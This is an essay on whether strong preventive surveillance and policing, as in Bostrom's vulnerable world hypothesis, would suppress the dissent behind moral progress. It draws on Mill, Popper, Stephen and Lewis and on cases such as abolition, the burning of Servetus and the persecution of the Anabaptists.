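# Suppression of Dissent by Security Institutions as a Threat to Moral Progress

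## The argument that preventing catastrophe could stop moral progress

Security institutions exist to prevent serious harm to a community. The FBI is one, and so was the Roman Inquisition, which tried people for heresy because its officials believed that false doctrine endangered both souls and states. These institutions have often acted against dissent, the open or private rejection of a prevailing doctrine, law or policy. Some of the people they punished held views that almost everyone later accepted.

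Some writers on human survival now argue that societies may need far stronger surveillance and policing to survive future technologies. Critics reply that powers strong enough to prevent mass murder could also be used to suppress dissenters who are right.

Such a dissenter contributes to moral progress, which is lasting improvement in moral beliefs or practices. The abolition of slavery is the standard example. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), a philosophical theory of moral progress, lists it and the emancipation of women among the cases that hardly anyone disputes. Sauer uses the term broadly enough to include a lasting fall in murder, even if better institutions caused it and nobody's conscience improved. Police forces can therefore produce moral progress as well as obstruct it.

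Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse is low and stays low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, describes a similar state, with "no significant year-on-year risk of human extinction". A world that had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and whose inspectors reliably caught anyone trying to rebuild them, would have reached existential security from nuclear war.

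Lock-in is the entrenchment of values or institutions so that they become very hard to change. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe value lock-in as freezing present moral and political views before humanity has had time to develop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the institutional example of a world government with no rival states, whose constitution might last for an extremely long time. Security and lock-in are both kinds of stability, and a world could have one without the other. The question is whether the measures used to achieve security would also cause lock-in.

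### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known case for stronger policing is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

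Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but students barred from studying physics would work out the method, foreign scientists would rediscover it, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. In any large population, a few people would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

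The hypothesis generalises from this. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
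- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation", which is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. He set it well short of extinction because he wanted to know when the losses would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

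He arrives at policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technology altogether would require nearly ending invention worldwide, which he thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes sense to slow particular dangerous lines of research, but this would mostly delay the danger. Changing people's motives does little when one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and over most of that range, half as many willing users would still be too many. Threats of punishment also fail because they do not deter these people.

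The remaining option is preventive policing, which means monitoring and intervening to stop a harmful act before it happens. But policing inside a country cannot restrain the state itself. If a technology gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first, only global governance, meaning a body able to bind states, would help. Some threats require both preventive policing and global governance. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, one state that declined to monitor its laboratories and citizens would put everybody else at risk. Other threats require much less. Heavy polluters, for instance, can be held to account afterwards without constant monitoring.

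Bostrom argues that a surveillance system may have to exist, perhaps on standby, before anyone knows what threat it will be needed for, because it takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. He grants that such a system makes oppression more likely and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism".

He argues only that the hypothesis gives governments a "pro tanto" reason to build it, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance", and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the idea seriously but calls the remedy extreme and says its benefit may not outweigh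 its drawbacks. He points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could ever exist. The strength of the reason for building the apparatus depends on how probable the hypothesis is. No one has a good way to measure that probability, so it is hard to weigh the reason against the drawbacks.

Bostrom acknowledges the danger that worries his critics. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He separately says that under surveillance, people with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity, and people who thought everything they said was on record would become guarded and conventional. His worst case depends on bad rulers taking control, but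 the critics' argument also applies to conscientious officials who enforce the values of their own time.

### The argument in five steps

Different writers supply different pieces of the critics' case, and its core goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion in 1859. In full it runs:

1. Present values contain serious errors.
2. Correcting errors of this kind has depended on dissent.
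3. The dissenters often looked dangerous to the authorities, or broke the law.
4. A preventive apparatus strong enough to avert catastrophe would stop many such people.
5. Such an apparatus would therefore preserve the errors.

Step 1 is a moral judgement about the present that relies on history. Steps 2 and 3 are historical claims that records can support or undermine. Step 4 is a prediction, and step 5, the conclusion, can be no more certain than that prediction.

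**Present values contain serious errors.** Most people would accept this in general but disagree about what the errors are. The usual support is induction: earlier societies tolerated grave wrongs that seemed normal to them. Sauer cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's figure that, in the era of abolition, about 95 per cent of the world's population worked under some form of involuntary servitude, which people typically justified by saying that nobody would work otherwise. Factory farming is a present-day candidate. Bostrom qualifies his praise of technology in a note to his paper by remarking that modern factory farming mistreats large numbers of animals. Evidence against the premise would have to show that the pattern no longer holds and that the remaining disagreements are minor. Sauer gives this view limited support, since he suspects that progress rarely consists in discovering new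 values and more often in understanding, or living up to, values that people already hold. But failing to live up to existing values can still be a serious error, as it is when a country professes equality and keeps slaves.

**Correction has depended on dissent.** The record on this premise is mixed. According to Sauer, Anderson's study of abolition found that moral argument alone achieved very little. Defenders of slavery answered appeals to the golden rule by reconciling it with social inequality, and answered objections to chains by pointing to military discipline. Contention worked better, which is Anderson's term for disruptive activity ranging from petitions and boycotts to civil disobedience, riots and war. This supports the premise, but in an uncomfortable form, because police forces exist to control much of this activity.

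Morals also change for reasons other than dissent. Sauer cites economists who called the washing machine and similar appliances "engines of liberation" because women's entry into paid work and politics closely tracked their spread. He adds that rising incomes and education tend to loosen deference to authority, and that pressure for reform sometimes comes from dissatisfied elites. If a society had corrected a serious error without any organised dissent beforehand, that would count against the premise. Several such cases would weaken it from "depended on" dissent to "was helped by" dissent. The women's movement is not such a case, because people still had to demand the vote, even if appliances may have sped the movement up.

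**The dissenters often looked dangerous or broke the law.** This premise would be weaker if most moral innovators (dissenters whose rejected views later won wide acceptance) turned out to have worked lawfully, under authorities who thought them harmless. The evidence for it may also be skewed by selection, because people remember the lawbreakers who were later vindicated and forget the far larger number who were not. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, observes that most lawbreaking is self-interested and harms others, such as fraud, theft, bribery, intimidation and evasion. This is compatible with the premise, since many innovators may have broken the law although very few lawbreakers are innovators. But it does show that strict enforcement would do a lot of ordinary good, and that innovators would be such a small share of the people caught that an honest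 official could easily miss them.

**A strong preventive apparatus would stop many dissenters.** The argument depends almost entirely on this prediction. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI systems that detect and penalise even the most minor offences would quash civil disobedience and could obstruct legal reform. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI could let authoritarian governments search vast amounts of data for dissenters. Dissenters could also be mistaken for plotters. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might back imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A policy that acts before any crime has to identify suspects partly by what they read and say and whom they meet, and dissenters stand out on those measures.

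Surveillance could stop moral progress even without arrests. Sauer describes harmful customs, such as foot-binding and genital cutting, that survive because each family believes the others approve. These customs can collapse quickly once private doubts become public. If people keep their doubts to themselves because they fear being recorded, nobody learns that the custom has lost its support.

The main reply is that the apparatus could have a narrow target. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, such as destroying a city. But large majorities have at times disapproved of heresy about as strongly, so the size of the majority does not protect a moral innovator. A state that held such powers for decades, used them against real attacks and left peaceful dissent alone would be better evidence against the prediction.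 Nielsen offers a partial example. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about people. But he acknowledges that Apple has no power of life and death over him, and visible harm to individuals is a poor measure of how much dissent people never voiced.

A security apparatus would preserve moral errors only if its suppression of dissent lasted. Past authorities had borders, and ideas and people crossed them. Sauer notes that abolitionists gained powerful evidence from sugar production in the West Indies, where observers could compare free workers in Jamaica with slaves in Cuba. The comparison was possible because the two islands had different laws. A single world authority could rule out such comparisons, so the argument is strongest against preventive policing combined with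 global governance, and weaker against surveillance by one state among many. Extinction would also end moral progress, so the risk of suppression has to be weighed against the risk of catastrophe.

### Four questions for each case

Historical cases show what earlier security institutions did with their powers, but they cannot test a prediction about institutions that nobody has built. The cases range from the burning of a heretic in 1553 to present-day counter-terrorism law, and asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable.

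Some authorities feared real violence, some feared disorder or damnation, and some used a public danger as a pretext for pursuing a private interest. A case is more relevant to catastrophe prevention if the authorities' fear was sincere and reasonable, because the people running a modern security apparatus would have such a fear too.

A security institution may have targeted a violent act, or it may have targeted a book, a meeting or a person's reputation. The more its target differed from the danger it feared, the more the case supports step 4.

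An authority that suppresses dissent can destroy a person without stopping their idea, or it can delay the idea by a generation. Even if the dissenters eventually win, the delay does harm because other people live under the error in the meantime.

The hardest question is what greater capacity would have changed, because it asks about events that never happened. If a dissenter survived because officials could not find the printer or act across a border, better surveillance might well have let them silence the dissenter. If officials knew where the dissenter was but a court stopped them, or they lost the will to continue, more capacity would have made little difference because law or politics had protected the dissenter.

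## Why Mill and Popper thought fallible authorities need dissenters

The best-known defence of dissent as a way of correcting errors is chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Sebastian Castellio and John Locke had earlier argued for tolerating religious dissent, and Mill extended the case to every subject. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper, writing during the Second World War, made a similar argument about political institutions. Both were fallibilists, meaning they thought any belief, however well supported, may be wrong, but neither concluded that a government must tolerate everything.

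### Mill's three possibilities

Mill begins with a government that coerces people only when the public agrees. He denies that even this government may silence a single dissenter. He says the loss falls mostly on everyone who might have heard the opinion, including people not yet born. What they lose depends on whether the opinion was true, partly true or false.

If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to give up an error. Those who want to suppress it will deny that it is true, but they can be wrong. Mill observes that nearly everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few take precautions against it. Most people trust whatever their own party, church or country believes, although the same accidents of birth that made someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking.

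Mill thought it more common for each side of a dispute to hold part of the truth than for one side to be entirely right. His example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked eighteenth-century civilisation as artificial and corrupting when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill judged that the admirers were closer to the truth overall, but that Rousseau supplied truths they lacked about the value of a simple life and the hypocrisies of polite society. A censor who banned Rousseau for being mostly wrong would have done harm by suppressing those truths, even though the censor's judgement of Rousseau was correct.

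Mill argued that even a wholly false opinion is useful, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them and eventually forget what they mean. He thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who professed that the poor are blessed but followed the customs of their class. This is the weakest of his three grounds. In *Mill and Milquetoast*, a critique of the whole argument, the philosopher David Lewis (1989) calls Mill remarkably optimistic for guessing that open contest will produce understanding, since it may produce warfare or a cloud of sophistries instead. Mill also hoped that teachers could find a substitute for real opponents once a question was settled. If they can, this ground gives little reason to protect a doctrine that is both false and dangerous.

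### Does silencing an opinion assume infallibility?

Mill writes that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He himself gives the obvious reply that authorities only need to act on their best judgement. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. On this view, an official who bans a doctrine he believes to be harmful is doing his duty on the evidence he has, without claiming special insight.

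Mill answers that acting on a belief is very different from forbidding anyone to refute it. People may reasonably act on a belief when others have had every chance to disprove it and have failed. A government that believes its war is just can fight while leaving critics free to call the war unjust, and may learn from them that it is mistaken. If it jails them, it loses much of its reason for trusting its belief. Mill notes that even the Catholic Church listens to a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint.

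This is a good answer to officials who feel certain because they never hear objections. It is less effective against officials who admit that they may be wrong but think the opinion too dangerous to allow. Mill replies that an opinion's harmfulness is as disputable as its truth, and that nobody can properly discuss whether it is harmful without being free to discuss whether it is true. This is a strong reason to allow argument about whether a doctrine is dangerous, but a weaker one to let the doctrine spread in the meantime if the damage would be irreversible.

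One compromise is to restrict debate to trusted people. Mill describes how Catholic clergy could read heretical books to answer them, while lay people needed special permission. A security institution might likewise let a few vetted experts discuss dangerous ideas in private. But Mill thought objections have to come from people who actually believe them and will press them as hard as they can. A panel the authorities pick for reliability will probably contain few such people.

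Mill protects opinions much more firmly than acts. In chapter 3 he says that a newspaper may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His view therefore allows a law against brewing a lethal pathogen. Publishing the recipe is harder to classify. It is speech, but his remedy for bad speech is more discussion, which would not make a published recipe secret again.

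### Marcus Aurelius and the success of persecution

Mill used Marcus Aurelius, the best ruler he could find, to show how little good intentions help. Marcus, Roman emperor from 161 to 180, was a Stoic philosopher whose ethical writings Mill thought barely distinguishable from the teachings of Christ. Marcus believed that reverence for the traditional gods held Roman society together, and that he had to keep it from falling apart. Christians openly rejected those gods, and Marcus could not foresee that their religion would one day bind society in a new way, so he authorised its persecution "under a solemn sense of duty".

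Historians dispute how much of the persecution during Marcus Aurelius's reign he ordered himself, since local officials and mobs were responsible for much of it. Mill's argument depends only on whether a wise and conscientious ruler could have approved of the persecution. Mill says that anyone who would punish a doctrine because it threatens to dissolve society has the same excuse Marcus had, and should first ask whether he is wiser than Marcus.

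Like the officials who would run a security apparatus meant to prevent catastrophe, Marcus Aurelius sincerely feared the collapse of a civilisation. But he relied on a theory about what holds societies together, which is very hard to test, whereas an official who fears an engineered pathogen can point to laboratory evidence about what it does. Mill's warning applies most strongly when officials move from controlling the pathogen to suppressing beliefs that they think might lead someone to use it.

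Some defenders of persecution said that the Romans had been entitled to persecute Christians, since truth always wins in the end. Mill attributes this view to Samuel Johnson and calls its premise a pleasant falsehood. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Persecution rooted Protestantism out of Spain and Italy, and probably would have done so in England if Queen Mary had lived. Christianity survived because the Roman persecutions were short, with long intervals between them.

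Mill overstates how thoroughly persecution has succeeded. He lists the Waldensians, a medieval religious movement, among those that persecutors crushed, yet Italy still has a Waldensian church. His explanation of how truths recover is more useful. He thinks a true opinion is no better than a false one at withstanding prison or the stake, but people keep rediscovering it until it escapes persecution for long enough to gain strength. On this account, recovery depends on gaps in enforcement, and a permanent worldwide security apparatus might leave none.

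### Experiments in living and the abolition of slavery

In chapter 3 Mill extends his argument from opinions to ways of life. People are fallible about how to live, so he wants them to try "experiments in living" and let others see the results. For example, few people will believe that a workplace can manage without a master until they have seen one that does.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this idea to explain how societies came to reject slavery. Sauer's claim that moral argument alone achieved little comes from her work. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath report on one of her lectures, recounts her example of John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruple. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it. In her view, such movements change what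 people regard as normal by establishing new ways of living that bear out their moral claims.

The British campaign began small. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes the flood of petitions to Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that united people across social and religious divides. Every household that gave up the sugar helped show its neighbours that they could manage without it.

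Emancipation was a far larger experiment. Debate could not settle whether people would work without compulsion. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, points out that every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then had to try some system of free labour. The freed people fought over its terms, and she argues that their resistance was critical in shaping how others understood freedom. She thinks such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

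This account gives dissenters a larger role than Mill's chapter 2 does, and it makes the conflict with policing worse because a state can allow pamphlets and still forbid the conduct that would test their ideas. Haiti's experiment began with an armed uprising of enslaved people, which any competent security institution of the time would have tried to prevent.

Fear of disorder also slowed the British campaign. According to HistPhil, a conservative backlash to the French Revolution temporarily halted the campaign, and the persistence of activists and the resistance of enslaved people revived it in the early nineteenth century. British ships kept carrying captives during the delay. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

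Anderson is drawing a general lesson from a few connected cases, and other moral changes may have worked differently. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the start of organised British abolitionism in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of his view, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but a persistent effort to ban it began only once. If abolition had been inevitable, he argues, several independent movements should have appeared. Brown's evidence makes a general law harder to prove. It also undercuts Mill's hope that people will rediscover a suppressed truth, because nobody knows how long another movement would have taken to appear if the British one had failed.

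### Popper on removing errors without violence

Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is about power more than belief. Popper asked how people could organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, and the natural answer was "the wisest". Popper thought that was a bad question because rulers are often mediocre or worse. He valued democracy chiefly because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed.

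Popper preferred small reforms to grand plans for a similar reason, since people can see what went wrong with a small reform and undo it. He argued that a planner who tries to remake a whole society will cause so much inconvenience that he has to ignore many complaints. The planner will suppress reasonable complaints along with unreasonable ones, and will then be unable to tell whether the plan is working.

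Popper's standard suggests testing any security apparatus by whether citizens who think it mistaken can find out what it does, campaign against it and vote to dismantle it. An apparatus that passed this test could be very powerful without causing lock-in. But a society can learn only from mistakes it survives, and a government cannot undo the release of a pathogen the way it can repeal a bad tax.

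Popper also set a limit to toleration. In a note to the same book he described the paradox of tolerance: if a society tolerates even the intolerant and will not defend itself against them, they will destroy both the society and tolerance. He wrote that suppressing intolerant opinions would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress, by force if necessary, movements that refuse to argue and that teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

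Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) is the usual example of a state that suppressed too little. In 1923 Adolf Hitler led an armed attempt to seize power in Munich. A sympathetic court sentenced him to five years for treason, but he was free in under a year, and his party was soon legal again. By July 1932 it was the largest in Germany, with 37 per cent of the vote. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and destroyed the republic within months.

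A longer sentence might well have changed this history, but it would have been punishment for an armed coup, which neither Mill nor Popper would have tolerated. The republic also restricted speech. It had a special law for its own protection, and several German states barred Hitler from speaking in public for part of the 1920s. These measures did not stop him, and by 1932 his followers had become what Mill calls "too strong a party to be effectually persecuted". The republic's own emergency powers then helped to destroy it. The national government used them in July 1932 to take control of Prussia, including its police, and Hitler's government used them in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties. Weimar is a good argument for punishing political violence early and impartially, but it gives little support to accumulating powers over opinion, because the people those powers were meant to stop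 may inherit them.

### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer whose father and grandfather had worked against slavery, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* explains that Stephen valued liberty only as a means to society's well-being. He compared it to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. He therefore thought that no simple principle could settle which liberties a state should protect, and that people had to weigh compulsion against liberty in each case.

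Stephen applied this reasoning even to the execution of Jesus, which Mill had treated as one of history's great injustices. The Bible and Interpretation's *The Biography of an Invented Man* recounts Stephen's reply that a governor like Pontius Pilate, whose duty was to keep the peace, would have started from different moral absolutes.

In a largely unflattering review of the book, also from 1873, Henry Sidgwick granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Mill, a utilitarian, judged actions and rules by their consequences, and Sidgwick thought Mill had forgotten the limits of that method when he laid down absolute rules for practice. The Spectator also leaned towards Stephen's side in 1874, after he answered two critics in a new preface.

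Mill's defenders can reply that a firm rule may have better consequences than case-by-case judgement, because officials who judge each case will tend to overrate the threat to themselves. Marcus Aurelius judged the case before him and got it wrong. Stephen himself wanted something close to a firm rule for privacy, which he said law and public opinion should scrupulously respect "in all cases whatever". He compared regulating private life to pulling an eyelash out of someone's eye with a pair of tongs. But if the rule is justified by its consequences, it has to give way when keeping it would do enough harm.

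### The dissenters history forgot

Mill's most famous examples, Socrates and Jesus, are also selective, since they leave out the cranks, fanatics and swindlers whom the authorities silenced with good reason. Someone who studies only the famous cases will conclude that persecutors are usually wrong. Mill's own list of crushed reformers includes Fra Dolcino, an Italian preacher whose followers plundered villages before an army defeated them in 1307.

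The objection defeats any claim that dissenters are usually right, but Mill needs only some of them to be right and the authorities to be bad at telling which. He also thinks that mistaken dissenters can be useful. Lewis adds that later thinkers may turn an error into a truth by moving it to a new context or using it as a metaphor, so a censor who suppresses the error may also prevent the discovery of that truth.

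Selection also works in the other direction. Where suppression succeeded completely, it erased the beliefs of some moral innovators along with those of the cranks. The surviving cases therefore can't show the true proportion of right to wrong dissenters, but we can still ask what proportion would justify toleration.

### When one right dissenter is worth many wrong ones

Suppose a country has 1,000 dissenting movements over a century and its officials cannot tell them apart. One is right, and its reforms will save 1 million lives. The other 999 are wrong, and each will cause an average of 500 deaths through things like bad medical advice and riots. Tolerating all of them saves 1 million lives and loses 499,500, a net gain of 500,500, even though 99.9 per cent of the dissenters are wrong. In general, toleration is worthwhile whenever the benefit from the right dissenter exceeds the number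 of wrong ones multiplied by the average harm each does.

Now suppose that each wrong movement also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth, about 8 billion people. That adds an expected loss of 8,000 lives per movement, or roughly 8 million for all 999. Toleration would then be expected to lose about 7.5 million more lives than it saves. It saves more lives than it loses only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 16 million per movement, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence. American judges later applied a similar calculation to dangerous speech, multiplying the gravity of a harm by its probability.

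Lewis gives an extreme version of the same problem. He imagines an Inquisitor who is benevolent, hates cruelty, admits that he may be mistaken and accepts every benefit of toleration that Mill lists. The Inquisitor also believes that heresy spreads by contact and leads to eternal damnation, which he considers infinitely worse than any earthly evil, so no finite list of benefits can outweigh it. For people who count all future generations, extinction is bad enough to have a similar effect, though it is not infinitely bad in the same sense.

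The arithmetic so far assumes that suppression works equally well on everyone. But a movement that wants to change minds has to act in public, while someone planning mass murder hides. If the authorities stop the one right movement but only a tenth of the wrong ones, they prevent about 850,000 expected deaths but lose the 1 million lives the right movement would have saved, so suppression does more harm than good. If they stop half of the wrong ones, suppression again does much more good than harm.

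Suppression is dangerous too. Lewis includes the secret police in his tally because effective suppression requires informers and dossiers that a would-be tyrant could take over. If that tyranny might be permanent, the expected loss could also run to millions of lives. He warns too that anyone who stops tolerating an enemy removes the enemy's incentive to tolerate them. This gives rival churches or parties a good reason to leave each other alone, but it would not restrain the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves.

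## The burning of Servetus and the case for religious toleration

On 27 October 1553 the city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician and theologian, for denying the doctrine of the Trinity and rejecting infant baptism. John Calvin, the city's leading Protestant minister, had pressed for the prosecution. The execution started a dispute about whether governments should punish heresy. Over the next 140 years, that dispute produced many of the arguments that Mill later applied to opinions of every kind.

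### How Geneva tried Servetus

Servetus had published two books against the Trinity by 1532, when he was in his early twenties. He then lived in France for about twenty years under the name Michel de Villeneuve, practising medicine and attending Catholic mass. He wrote long letters to Calvin, who lost patience with him. In 1546 Calvin told a fellow minister, William Farel, that he would not let Servetus leave Geneva alive if he ever came there.

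Early in 1553 Servetus secretly printed about 1,000 copies of a new book, *Christianismi Restitutio* ("The Restoration of Christianity"), at Vienne in south-eastern France. A friend of Calvin's in Geneva exposed him in a letter to a Catholic cousin. The French inquisitor questioned Servetus but released him for lack of evidence, so the friend, apparently with Calvin's help, sent some of the letters Servetus had written to Calvin. These gave the Inquisition, which Geneva's Protestants regarded as an enemy, the proof it needed, and the inquisitor arrested Servetus in April. He escaped three days later, and a court at Vienne sentenced him in his absence and burned his effigy. He set out for Italy by way of Geneva, where the authorities arrested him on 13 August.

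The trial was careful by the standards of the time. According to Philip Schaff's *History of the Christian Church* (CCEL), a nineteenth-century work sympathetic to Calvin, Geneva's council had Calvin extract 38 objectionable statements from Servetus's books, let Servetus answer them in writing, and sent the exchange to the Reformed churches of Bern, Zürich, Schaffhausen and Basel. All four condemned his theology, though none explicitly recommended death. These outside reviewers could catch a misquotation, but they could hardly question whether denying the Trinity should be a crime, because they all shared Calvin's view of the doctrine. Calvin's political opponents on the council tried to save Servetus and failed. Calvin asked the council to behead Servetus instead of burning him, but it refused.

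Servetus did not believe in toleration either. In September he asked the council to put Calvin on trial, exterminate him as a magician and give Servetus his property. Servetus is also not clearly a moral innovator, since most Christian churches still teach the Trinity, which he denied. The moral innovators were the people who said that nobody should die for such views, and very few Europeans would now disagree with them.

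Calvin published a defence of the execution early in 1554, and all the ministers of Geneva signed it. He argued chiefly from the laws of Moses against idolatry and blasphemy, which he thought still bound Christian rulers. He held that God's honour came before every human tie, so a judge had to suppress even his pity for friends and relations. Calvin added that anyone who called it unjust to execute heretics would "knowingly and willingly incur their very guilt", which made disputing the penalty itself an offence. According to CCEL, some of his allies feared that Catholics would use the case to justify killing Protestants in France.

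### Why the authorities saw heresy as a threat to public safety

Servetus's accusers described heresy as a disease. Calvin's secretary, Nicolas de la Fontaine, was the formal plaintiff. In the charges he brought on 14 August, translated in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Complaint of Nicholas de la Fontaine Against Servetus*, he accused Servetus of scattering "poison" and printing a book that "has infected many people". This comparison supports policing books and conversation preventively, because if beliefs spread like an infection, even a gentle and solitary heretic is dangerous, and a government that waits for visible harm will act too late.

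The authorities also thought heresy undermined civil order. Subjects swore allegiance before God, and rulers claimed that God had appointed them, so an attack on the common faith seemed to be an attack on the basis of obedience. The public prosecutor asked Servetus whether he knew that his doctrine was pernicious, since it favoured Jews and Turks, and whether he had studied the Koran. An Ottoman army had besieged Vienna 24 years earlier, and sympathy with Islam could look like sympathy with an enemy. But nobody accused Servetus of plotting violence, and he had no organised followers. The historian Edward Gibbon later wrote that Geneva could not even claim in its defence that he had endangered church or state.

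The most powerful reason concerned the afterlife. Theodore Beza, Calvin's ally and later his successor, argued in 1554 that heresy is much worse than murder because it destroys the soul. On this view, a heretic may cause endless suffering, while a murderer only shortens a life that would have ended anyway. Lewis's benevolent Inquisitor reasons in the same way.

However, if damnation is an infinite loss, persecution risks that loss too, because a government that enforces a false doctrine may damn everyone it persuades. The size of the stakes therefore cannot settle whether to persecute. The decision depends on how likely the authorities are to be right, and the appeal to damnation gives no evidence about that.

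### Münster and the peaceful Anabaptists

Some of the sects that rulers feared were dangerous. Anabaptists believed that only people old enough to profess a faith should be baptised, so they rebaptised adults. Many also refused to swear oaths or bear arms. In 1529 the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire's princes and cities, ordered the death of every rebaptised adult without prior inquiry by church judges. According to CCEL, there were nearly two thousand executions in the German lands by 1530. The victims included Michael Sattler, a former monk whom Catholic authorities burned in May 1527, a few months after he had helped write a statement of belief that forbade Anabaptists to use the sword.

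In February 1534 a militant group took control of Münster in north-western Germany. The group's leader, Jan Matthys, was a Dutch baker who prophesied that the world was about to end. His followers drove out residents who refused rebaptism and began to abolish private property. The local prince-bishop besieged the city, and Matthys died in a sortie that April. His successor, Jan van Leiden, introduced polygamy, proclaimed himself king and executed people who resisted him. Many inhabitants starved before the besiegers broke into the city in June 1535. Other militants seized a monastery in Friesland and attacked the town hall of Amsterdam that year.

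The rising at Münster confirmed the fear that some Anabaptists would turn to violence, but it does not justify the decree of 1529. Executions before and after the decree failed to prevent the rising, and they killed leaders such as Sattler who would have argued against it. No one can know whether those leaders could have stopped Matthys.

After Münster, rulers had a vivid reason to distrust every Anabaptist. Menno Simons, a former Dutch priest, gathered followers who rejected violence and condemned what had happened there, but the authorities hunted them too. In 1569 the Dutch Anabaptist Dirk Willems was escaping across a frozen pond when the man chasing him fell through the ice. Willems turned back and pulled him out, but the authorities burned Willems anyway. He was a false positive, a harmless person whom officials wrongly classed as dangerous.

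Philip of Hesse, a Lutheran prince, helped the bishop besiege Münster, yet in 1540 he could boast that he had never executed an Anabaptist for belief alone. His record counts against the prediction that a government facing real violence will always suppress peaceful dissent too. But Philip was an exception, and the other Lutheran princes at the Diet of 1529 had accepted the decree he opposed.

### Castellio and Bayle on who decides what heresy is

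The first major reply to Calvin, a collection of writings against persecution, appeared at Basel in March 1554 with a false place of publication and several invented authors. Scholars usually credit the preface to Sebastian Castellio, a French scholar who had once been Calvin's friend. He said that after looking carefully into the meaning of "heretic", he could find only that people use the word for those they disagree with. The charge therefore depends on who holds power, so a Calvinist who was orthodox in Geneva became a heretic on crossing into France.

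In the preface translated in Evangelical Arminians' *About Heretics*, Castellio contrasts doctrine with conduct. He says that Jews, Turks and Christians all agree that brigands and traitors are evil, and nobody needs to write books to prove it. Christians have argued for centuries about baptism and free will, he says, because those matters are obscure. He also argues that each sect considers the others heretical, so if all sects acted on Calvin's principle, they would exterminate every sect but one.

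Castellio's test has two weaknesses. Agreement can be mistaken, as it long was about slavery, and Castellio accepted the common view that atheists deserved to be abhorred. The result also depends on whose agreement counts. Catholics and Protestants both condemned Servetus, so the test protects him only if the views of Jews and Muslims count too, and Castellio was unusual in including them.

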